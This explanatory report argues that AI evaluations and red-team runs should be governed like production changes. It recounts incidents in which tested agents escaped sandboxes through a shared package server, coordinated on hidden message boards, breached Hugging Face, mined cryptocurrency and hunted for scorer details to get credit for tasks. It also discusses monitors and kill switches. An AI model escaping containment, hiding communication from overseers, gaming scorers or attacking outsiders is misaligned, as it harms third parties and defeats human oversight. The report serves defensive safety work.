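# Treating AI evaluations and red-team runs as production changes

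## Why an AI test can be treated as a change to production

AI developers, government institutes and specialist contractors test AI models to find out what they can do and where they fail. In many of these tests, the model now receives a task, a computer and a set of tools, and works for long stretches without a person choosing its steps. Some of those computers can reach the internet, or systems on which other people depend. One proposal is that a test that can affect a live system should go through the same checks that organisations already use for changes to such systems. Somebody would assess the risk, a named owner would approve the test, its access would be limited, somebody would watch it run, and somebody would be able to stop it.

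The case for the proposal grew stronger in the summer of 2026. Within about two weeks, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that models had acted against real organisations during testing.

### The gates

A production system is one that real users, customers or other organisations depend on, including its data and credentials. Engineers write and test new code on separate copies. A change to the live system is a production change, and large organisations commonly put such changes through change management, a fixed sequence of steps meant to keep one person's mistake from affecting everyone. Published standards describe versions of this sequence. The table lists the usual steps, each with its counterpart for an AI test.

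| Step | Software change to a live system | AI test that can reach a live system |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An engineer writes down what will change and why | The tester writes down the model, the task, the tools and which safeguards are off |
| Impact assessment | Reviewers list the systems and users that a fault could affect | Reviewers list everything the test can reach, directly or through a shared server |
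| Approval | The system's owner accepts the risk | A named owner accepts the risk, including the risk to outsiders |
| Limited rollout | The change goes first to a few machines or users | A few supervised runs come before the thousands |
| Monitoring | Staff watch error rates and alarms | A live monitor checks each run as it happens and can block an action |
| Rollback | Engineers restore the previous version | Staff stop the runs, revoke credentials and repair what they can |
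| Review | The team studies what went wrong and amends the procedure | Staff read the records of the runs, including runs that scored well |

An AI test can be treated as a change to production, even when nobody means to alter anything, because change management reviewers ask what the work could do to the live system if it went wrong. For the same reason, a database upgrade needs approval even if it should leave every record as it was.

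The comparison is weaker for rollback. An engineer can restore last week's version of a payment program, but nobody can make an outside company's passwords secret again after a model has read them. The steps before the run and the ability to stop it early therefore matter more in an AI test.

A committee could not approve every run of an evaluation that has thousands. An owner can instead approve a configuration, which specifies the model, its tools, the network it runs on and which safeguards are off. Replacing any of these creates a new configuration that needs a new assessment. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows why that matters. The institute had given test agents open internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. On the change-management view, switching to a stronger model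 was itself a change, even if every network setting stayed the same.

Daniel Alabi, who teaches electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, argues that a long-running task can create new risk as it proceeds, so each change should prompt a reassessment of the model's abilities and tools and a new decision on whether to let it continue (reported in Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). A committee cannot make these decisions fast enough, though a live monitor might.

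AI companies already do something similar in other parts of their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company froze all changes to its production training environments, the tasks on which its Claude models practise, for roughly a month in April 2026. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could game, and reinstated them only after repair. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification. Some problems still got through because human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms.

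Evaluations got less of this attention. Anthropic conceded that its hardening work that spring had missed them, especially those that outside parties ran. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that neither the protections around its released products nor its monitoring of models' written reasoning had covered the evaluations that went wrong that July. At both companies, evaluations were at or outside the risk boundary, which encloses everything that an organisation's risk assessment, controls and incident response cover.

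Test environments are a familiar weak spot in ordinary software too. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, a briefing for company boards, Bloch warns that they often contain production data under weaker controls, with less monitoring and broader access, and advises companies to treat AI testing environments as high risk. Anthropic concluded in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that evaluation environments increasingly need to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in. Meeting that standard is less than full change control, because a well-secured environment can still lack an owner, an approval or a tested way to stop a run.

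### What happens when an agent is under test

An evaluation harness is the software that runs such a test. It gives the model its task and tools, runs the model, records what it does and scores the result. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to run a command, the harness has the command carried out and returns the output to the model. This repeats until the task ends.

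The commands usually run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from everything else. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect, the institute's widely adopted open-source harness, sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The separation depends on the person who builds the test. According to AISI's documentation page *Sandboxing*, a tool call starts in the harness's own process, and only the work it triggers, such as a shell command, goes to the sandbox. If the tool's author doesn't send that work to the sandbox, it runs outside, alongside the harness.

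AISI grades isolation on three axes: the tools the model has, the strength of the barrier between the sandbox and the machine it runs on, and the systems the model can reach over the network. Strong isolation on one axis does not make up for weak isolation on another. In AISI's own incident, the agents needed only outbound access (the ability to open connections to the internet) and did not break out of their sandboxes.

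A red-team run is a test in which people or models attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The AI may be the target, the attacker or both.

An ordinary test script performs the steps its programmer wrote. If the server it needs is down, the script fails and reports an error. An agent tries something else, and AISI observed that agents explore routes their operators did not intend. Anthropic noted that cybersecurity tests select for persistence and creativity in working around obstacles. The agent's workaround may be cheating, a risk that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other evaluators have found in tests of agents with tools.

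Testers also remove protections on purpose. A released model usually comes with classifiers, which detect and block misuse. Tests with reduced safeguards leave these out because they would hide how much the underlying model can do. Anthropic acknowledged that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, and that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents.

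Repetition also makes rare behaviour likely to occur at least once. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, about one in 23,500. If each run independently carried that chance, the probability of at least one break-in among *n* runs would be 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^*n*, or about 35 per cent for 10,000 runs. The actual risk was less evenly spread, since four of the six runs belonged to a single evaluation. The danger therefore lay in particular configurations, which is a reason to require approval at the configuration level.

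### Three kinds of test, by what they can reach

These gates would be a waste of time for many AI tests. A question-and-answer benchmark, for example, sends the model a question, perhaps from a law exam, and compares the reply with an answer key. The model has no tools, so its answers change nothing outside the test. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-team testing from its guidance on running evaluations. It also excludes tests of agents, because they raise further questions, such as how to configure the sandbox.

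An agent in a sealed environment has tools, but every machine it can reach is supposed to belong to the test. A typical example is a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the model must break into a target and retrieve hidden data. The person approving such a test mainly needs to know whether the environment is actually sealed. A model can sometimes reach a forbidden system through a permitted one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out through a shared software server and went on to compromise Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A model can also get outside access through tools, such as web search, that its provider runs on its own servers. On the test platform of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a tester who chooses strict isolation has to allow such tools explicitly.

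Other tests deliberately give agents or human attackers access to live systems or the open internet. AISI's cybersecurity tests did this, partly so that agents could download the software they needed. Attack exercises on a bank's working systems are another example. Full change control suits these tests well because a mistake can affect people who never agreed to take part.

Whether a test is sealed or live depends on the actual network, whatever the paperwork records. Anthropic and its contractor both believed that the environments in Anthropic's three incidents had no internet access, and told the models so. A prudent owner would treat a supposedly sealed test as live until somebody has confirmed that it has no internet access.

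### How much access to allow

One option is to isolate tests completely. The software developer Simon Willison leaned this way when he called it surprising that AISI had run agents without network sandboxing, and entirely unsurprising that the agents then attacked real targets. But isolation makes tests less realistic, and it can fail, since OpenAI's breach began in an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

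AISI long preferred to give agents realistic access, reasoning that a fair measurement gives the agent what a capable human attacker would have. Its simplified test networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell from those results whether a model would succeed against well-defended systems. Realistic access needs close monitoring, but in July 2026 AISI had only general security monitoring, which raised the alarm after the fact.

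Models that stop by themselves are another possible safeguard, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposes to depend on this alone, and AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on the model's choice. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model ended its attack when it recognised that the target was real. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

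A fourth position is that only tests above a risk threshold need full change control. AISI's sandboxing toolkit already called for stronger isolation for more capable models and higher stakes, with senior owners and technical leads deciding case by case. METR's platform offers a standard level and a strict one. At the strict level, internet access is off until the tester turns it on, either in general or for individual hosts. But someone has to set the threshold, and it may be wrong for models released a year later.

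Change control cannot determine how realistic a test must be, because that is a question about measurement. Under any of these positions, though, it can require a person to justify the access and make that justification lapse after an event such as the arrival of a new model. AISI has adopted part of this approach since its incident. Its testers will now have to justify internet access, which will no longer be the default.

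### Two early warnings

AI agents had gained access to the infrastructure around their tasks well before the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the September 2024 safety report on its o1 models, describes a capture-the-flag task whose target failed to start because of a bug in the test infrastructure. When the model, a version of o1-preview without its additional safety training, could not connect to the target, it searched the network. It found a control interface that a misconfiguration had left open on the machine hosting the tests, and used it to obtain the flag.

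OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from a model. It also saw elements of power seeking, because when the goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources and used them in an unexpected way to achieve it. OpenAI said nothing beyond the test was in danger, because the infrastructure's security did not depend on the barrier that had failed.

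The model in this episode had limited hacking ability. The final version of o1-preview, which performed about as well, solved 43 per cent of high-school-level challenges and 7.3 per cent of professional ones, with twelve attempts at each. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as low. A threshold based only on hacking skill would have allowed the test. Checking that the target had started and what else the model could reach would have had a good chance of catching both faults.

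The other case comes from training, which uses much the same equipment as testing: an agent, its tools and a sandbox. It involves ROME, an open-source coding agent from a team within Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical paper, describes the episode. The team first released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The episode drew wider attention in March 2026 through reports such as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

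The first warning came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers training ROME, an AI agent. The team met urgently and suspected a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning with no clear pattern in time. The team then matched the firewall's timestamps against its own training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. ROME had opened a remote-access channel to an outside address and diverted processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. The alerts also pointed to attempts to probe the internal network.

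No prompt had asked for any of this, and the tasks did not require it. The mining took computing power away from training, and the team described the behaviour as a side effect of letting an agent use tools freely while rewarding it for results during training. Their account gives little support to the explanation in Bloch's briefing that the agent mined to get more computing power for its job. The team's sandbox software had its own controls on outbound traffic, but the alarm came from the cloud provider's ordinary security monitoring.

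## How OpenAI's ExploitGym tests reached live systems

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began during OpenAI's tests with ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well models can attack software. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the models off the internet, but they escaped through a shared server that was there to supply ordinary software packages.

### The environment as designed

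*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real security flaws that developers have since fixed. The agent receives a flawed program and an input that triggers the flaw. It must turn these into a working attack and prove success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, as in a capture-the-flag task. OpenAI ran the tasks with reduced safeguards.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, an isolated environment that shares the core of the operating system with its host machine. The agent had the tools of a normal computer, such as a command line and Python. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately and varied it by workload. Some workloads could browse through WebCache, an internal service that fetched web pages under central rules. OpenAI (2026) stated in its first public account that ExploitGym runs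 were allowed to use the network only to install packages.

Packages are ready-made pieces of software that programmers normally download from public registries. To supply them without giving the containers internet access, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. When a container requested a package, Artifactory returned a stored copy or downloaded one from a public registry and saved it for later requests. OpenAI chose this setup partly for reliability.

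The design was ordinary. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues also gave agents network access for installing packages and little else. Their proxy allowed connections only to a short list of sources, for security and to stop agents from looking up answers on the web.

### Indirect access through the package server

The ban on internet access applied to the containers, but Artifactory had to reach the internet to fetch anything. An agent that could make Artifactory request an address of the agent's choosing therefore had indirect internet access, whatever the rules for its own container.

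On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

The server also connected runs that OpenAI meant to isolate, because many workloads used the same copy of Artifactory and logged in with the same credential. That credential allowed uploads, so without exploiting any security flaw, an agent could leave a file on the server for another agent to find. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes how a leftover upload credential became a shared memory for the agents.

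The habit began in training, on tasks with missing materials. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet could not open the online documents its task referred to. It tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory, leaving a file behind. On 12 May another agent left a note asking for a missing database file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating an improvised message board on the server. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through Artifactory.

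In late June, agents working on ExploitGym found a flaw that let them become administrators of the server. They used the flaw so heavily that the server became unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it over the next two days, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again. That afternoon, agents started a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the board required only the permissions needed to install packages.

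### What the agents reached

OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence.

| Dates in 2026 | System | What the agents did there |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June to 5 July | OpenAI's package server | Took administrator rights and ran their own code, until OpenAI took the server offline |
| From 8 July | The rebuilt package server | Reached the internet and exchanged messages and files; regained administrator rights on 13 July |
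| 9 to 13 July | Accounts at other online services | Relayed traffic and stored data |
| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's production systems | Ran code, collected credentials and copied private data and source code |
| 19 July | OpenAI's research infrastructure | Took control of a machine beneath the package server and read 956 stored secrets |

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

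The agents got into other services largely with credentials that users had already exposed online. They found one in a public archive of pasted text and 14 more, all for Hugging Face accounts, in a public dataset. OpenAI reported in its July updates that the models had used four accounts in the incident, each on a different service, and had only read from two of them.

They ran the attack from a computing environment that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had rented. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the customer had left open an access point that let anyone on the internet run code. Modal's own platform was not breached.

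Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a specially built dataset to Hugging Face. A production server disclosed some of its credentials when it processed the file. By that afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that work as a unit. They collected credentials for the internal network, cloud accounts, source code and staff messaging system. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and proposed the change, but it never reached Hugging Face's live software.

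Agents were also active on OpenAI's own infrastructure, though OpenAI found that this activity had not contributed to the Hugging Face breach. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents read secrets that day, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents also created connections that could have exposed part of the research environment to internet traffic.

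### The harm to Hugging Face

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including the preparation for the attack. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, about 4,900 of these actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had obtained anything from a production server. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

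Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told the magazine that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it requested only a simulation. But the agents did make changes elsewhere, including starting their own privileged workloads in connected clusters.

Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. The agents also read operational records of search queries. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. According to OpenAI, agents copied some of the private data and production secrets into public repositories, at least partly in encrypted form, so that other agents could collect them.

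Hugging Face had to recover from the attack without having agreed to take part in any test and without yet knowing who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company closed the routes by which the agents had run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company then began replacing other secrets as a precaution, tightened its rules on what could run in its clusters, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens.

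During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines.

OpenAI could rebuild its own package server, but it could not undo the copying of Hugging Face's code or do Hugging Face's recovery work. An assessment limited to OpenAI's own machines would have left out most of this harm.

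### The tasks that no model had solved

After the incident, OpenAI checked how often its models had solved each ExploitGym task. For 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, no model had produced a correct answer in many attempts. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. If the percentage counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

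Some of these tasks may be very hard, and others may be impossible because the flaw the agent receives cannot be turned into a working attack. Wang and colleagues had warned in May 2026 that some flaws might not be exploitable, and acknowledged that they did not have a proven solution for every task.

In the ExploitGym experiments, GPT-5.5 captured the hidden data in 210 tasks, but in 90 of those it used a different flaw from the one it was supposed to exploit. A few agents dismissed the assigned flaw as useless and searched for entirely new ways into the target. This all happened inside the test targets, but it was evidence that an agent might widen its search when its assigned approach fails.

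OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. The effect of reasoning time is hard to separate from the effect of task difficulty, because an agent that cannot solve its task also has more reason to keep going.

Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the solutions, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation. METR, which analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about the automated scorer. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers, but the ExploitGym paper had led them to expect a second check on how they had obtained those answers. They were trying to find out how to pass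 that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

METR's explanation is better supported, since Hugging Face had to infer motives from the outside. However, METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and warns that these agents were often unreliable. Under either explanation, the agents being tested attacked an outside company to get credit for tasks they could not solve as intended.

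### What a change review would have caught

A reviewer could have spotted the shared credential from the configuration alone, because it let agents upload files when they only needed to download packages. OpenAI removed the credential on 5 and 6 July, days before the breach of Hugging Face, but by then that was not enough, and the agents found another way to communicate.

An earlier review might have helped more, because the research model that set up the July message board had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some models for exploiting infrastructure outside their tasks, which strengthened the behaviour.

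The shared server was the more important risk, and an impact assessment should have identified it. A reviewer only had to ask what an agent could reach if it took control of the server, which required no knowledge of any flaw in Artifactory. The agent could reach the internet and the work of every other run that used the server. OpenAI could have given each run a fixed collection of packages, downloaded in advance, on a server with no outside connection. That would have closed the main route out, but a package missing from the collection could have made a task fail. Missing materials had led agents to start searching in May.

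When OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, it knew that agents had taken over the previous server, and it had just changed the environment by building a new one. Under change control, the restart would have needed a fresh assessment. Blocking functions addressed the flaw that OpenAI had found, but the server was still connected to the outside.

The server's settings also deserved a check, because several of the newly fixed flaws could combine into a critical attack if a setting called Anonymous Access was on, according to JFrog's release notes (quoted in ToolsLib, 2026). JFrog leaves this setting off by default and advises against using it in production. OpenAI mentions that anyone could read parts of the server's store without logging in, which suggests that some form of anonymous access was available. The setting may still have been off, because JFrog later disclosed a flaw that could grant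 an anonymous token even then.

The unsolved tasks were visible too, but it is less clear what a reviewer should have done about them. Dropping every task that no model had solved would have been the simplest rule, but it would have removed 659 tasks and left only the 239 that agents had solved in Wang and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's models later found correct answers to at least 461 of those 659, though OpenAI's count may include answers reached by unintended routes. The smaller benchmark would therefore have missed much of the progress it was meant to measure. A reviewer could instead have put the unsolved tasks in a stricter environment, limited the time spent on them, or let an agent stop and report that the task seemed impossible.

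A reviewer can also read the instructions in a test's configuration. OpenAI had run the models with a lightweight, generic prompt. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it used the harness and prompt from one of its products, which encourage a model to stay within bounds, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task fell by more than a factor of 100. Such instructions can still allow a model to attack its assigned target, so they may interfere little with the test. They can't replace isolation in a test with tens of thousands of runs.

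A review would probably have missed the specific flaws in Artifactory, which JFrog confirmed were zero-days, meaning that the maker did not know about them and had no fix. JFrog's public list of security advisories suggests that many flaws were still undiscovered. It gained one Artifactory entry between early August 2024 and late July 2026, and 43 more between 27 July and 28 August. The agents did not use all of these, and some affected only older versions. The last of the 43 could give an outsider administrator rights under the default configuration. Attackers were reportedly using it by September, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

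A reviewer could not have produced that list in June, but could have assumed that a large, complicated server contained unknown flaws, especially when the test was designed to find out how well a model could exploit flaws. Patch checks would have helped only slightly. The agents did use a publicly known Linux flaw on 19 July to take control of a machine beneath the package server, but the attack on Hugging Face had already ended.

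OpenAI also could not have inspected the other organisations in the chain. The open access point at Modal, the credentials that users had left online and the weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing were all outside its control. Willison quotes Hugging Face's lesson that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more serious for defenders. A tester that has not isolated its agents should expect them to find some of these weaknesses.

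### OpenAI's redesign of isolation

From 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine, and at first it blocked outbound access for all of them. It also blocked the agents' access to Artifactory and later removed the server from the environment. In its first statement, the company accepted that the new restrictions would slow research.

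In the permanent design, code from high-risk or untrusted models must run inside a virtual machine. Unlike a container, a virtual machine has its own copy of the operating system, so an agent that takes over that copy does not yet control the machine underneath. This makes escape harder, but it would not have been enough in July, because the agent that took control of a virtual machine on 9 July used the package server to get past the network controls.

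OpenAI is therefore adding two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster it runs in. If each layer failed to stop one attempt in 100, and the failures were independent, both would fail on one attempt in 10,000. Most of that gain would disappear if one stolen administrator credential could switch off both layers. This is a practical concern because the agents had access to stored secrets on 19 July. OpenAI's plan partly addresses it with controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

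The rules now also bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through another system, as well as directly. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still use. It is also developing tools that use its own models to test repeatedly whether the barriers hold. Such testing is sensible because a review on paper cannot find flaws that nobody knows about.

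As an exception, even a high-risk workload may use a service that supplies stored internet content if a specific workflow requires it. This needs particular care because the service sits between the agents and the outside world, much as Artifactory did. OpenAI's earlier version, WebCache, allowed more than reading. On 26 May, agents in training used it to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. An owner approving the new service would need to know whether it can send data out as well as bring it in, whether several runs share it, and what an agent could reach by taking control of it.

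## How OpenAI's alerts were handled and its tests were stopped

OpenAI's staff noticed agents misusing the shared package server three times before the breach of Hugging Face: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July 2026. They paused some tests in July but restarted them within days. They shut ExploitGym down on 19 and 20 July, nearly a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

After a problem is detected, somebody has to understand what it means, and somebody needs the authority to end the test. A standing stop rule makes it less urgent to understand the problem. The owner decides before the test which events will end it, such as any internet connection from an environment that should have none. When one of these events occurs, the person on duty stops the run and then investigates.

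### The warnings in May and June

Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A standing rule would have required the team to stop those runs and close the route until somebody could explain it, which the team could have done without knowing which flaw the agents had used.

Such a rule would have had to cover training as well as evaluations, because the agents that OpenAI describes from that month were mostly in training. Closing the package server would also have interrupted every other workload that used it, and a research team that happens to notice one agent may not have the authority to do that.

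On 27 June, a security monitoring tool detected something scanning the research network for open connections. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Detection had worked, and the responders had correctly identified the test, the server and the message board, but they apparently did not see how serious the activity was. OpenAI has not explained the advice. One possible reason is that scanning looks normal in a test of hacking skill, but the task was to attack an assigned program, and the research network was not part of that task. If the rule had been that any activity outside the assigned target ends the run, the responders' findings would have been enough to stop it.

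The advice was harmful because of its timing. Agents had taken administrator rights on the package server the evening before the alert, and they began running their own code there on 29 June. Stopping the tests on 27 June would have halted them before the agents ran that code and two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. But the stop might only have delayed the breach if OpenAI had later restarted the tests without closing the route to the internet.

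It is also unclear who could have overruled the on-call staff, since OpenAI describes them as giving advice and does not say who made the decision. OpenAI did have an incident plan. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public description of its safety procedures, outlines steps for judging an incident's severity, notifying the right teams and containing the damage. The description gives no threshold for stopping a test run and applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. The full plan may be more specific, but OpenAI is now adding rules to it for when to escalate an incident and who makes decisions, which suggests that these were missing or too vague.

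Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should" have.

### The restart on 7 July

While restoring the package server on 5 July, after the previous night's outage, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that an intruder had administrator-level control. They opened a security incident, took the server offline and kept a copy of its storage. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

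According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. But the responders to the June alert had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The rebuild then happened to erase the board from the live server.

OpenAI therefore treated the incident mainly as a software flaw, which it blocked and reported to the server's maker. That diagnosis was accurate but incomplete, because the agents still had a reason to look for another way out.

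OpenAI had paused a number of evaluations during the investigation, so it could stop them when it chose to. METR reports that OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July but does not say who at OpenAI approved it. Researchers then launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. The earliest run in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC, and an agent was on the internet about three hours later.

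A stop rule needs a matching rule for restarting. In this case, the restart rule could have required one named person to review every earlier alert about ExploitGym, including the finding of 27 June, before approving the restart. That person could also have asked for a small, closely watched batch of runs before the full launch. A small batch might have missed the problem, since only a minority of the agents joined the board, but it would have limited the number of agents that could work together.

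### From the breach to the halt

OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning covered many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these evaluations. When its network controls blocked an escaped agent on 9 July, nobody stopped the run. OpenAI is now drafting escalation triggers that include failed attempts to get around a boundary.

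Many of the agents stopped for reasons that METR could not establish, perhaps by accident. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the runs on the message board ended at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. METR suspects that an outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

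OpenAI still did not know that its own models were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led to a halt came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual use of accounts linked to the package server. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read OpenAI's stored secrets. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert, the time expected for a severe warning under OpenAI's new procedure, would have come more than two hours before agents read the secrets.

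Even so, the response was much better than in June. The responders had good reason to stop the runs, and did so themselves, before they knew of any connection to Hugging Face. They found that connection on 20 July, when credentials the agents had left behind matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

Besides ending the runs, responders shut down six workloads that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, all in the first hours of 20 July. That day OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from starting and removed it from its list of available evaluations.

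The main research model could still run on other tasks, so OpenAI had to stop the model separately. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using its model family and locked the stored copies. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of other models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another, little-used version that it had only just identified. This sequence suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of the model's versions and where they were running, which is needed to be sure that an order to stop a model has worked.

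OpenAI was more cautious about restarting this time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one workload at a time which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards models for results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI kept ExploitGym off and did not automatically clear its less risky cybersecurity tests to resume.

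### The parts of a kill switch

A kill switch is a tested means of stopping a run, a class of runs or a model, with a named person or rule authorized to trigger it. OpenAI's plan contains most of the necessary parts, but several were unfinished when the company published it in August.

| Part | How it works | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitoring | Detectors and AI models examine agents' reasoning and actions | Required for reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
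| Paging at all hours | The most severe alerts page staff, who may end the runs | In place |
| 30-minute rule | Staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In place, as an instruction to staff |
| Selective halt | Responders stop all runs of one workload, agent or task type across the company | In development |
| Automatic termination | Runs end if the paged staff do not respond within a short time | In development |
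| Decision rights | Rules specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart | In development |

The monitoring works in stages to save computing power. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step of its output. When they detect something suspicious, larger AI systems examine the whole sequence of reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

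On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule, they are now expected to pause a run unless they can establish that the alert was a false positive. The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary.

Whether a test must be paused depends on what counts as a false alert. Responders confirmed that the June alert was correct, so a strict reading would have required a pause. But a responder could also dismiss an alert as false because scanning is normal in a hacking test, which would repeat the mistaken judgment made in June. OpenAI could prevent this by counting an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or stayed within the assigned target.

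OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a problem. Responders have another 30 minutes, so a pause would come within about an hour if both targets are met. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the days-long attack on Hugging Face, but not every step of it. On 11 July, for example, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from one of its servers.

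A selective halt would let responders stop runs by task type, agent type or class of workload, without tracking down each run. They could stop every ExploitGym run, whichever model was taking the test, or stop one model on every task. They could also stop all cybersecurity evaluations if they did not yet know which test was responsible. In July, OpenAI had to stop the active runs, disable the evaluation and then find the models in separate steps over ten days.

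Automatic termination stops a run even if nobody answers the page. It will sometimes end a harmless run and waste computing time, but a tester can usually run the evaluation again. Mistakenly shutting down a live service that customers use would do more harm, so an automatic stop is easier to justify for a test than for most production systems. OpenAI's eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

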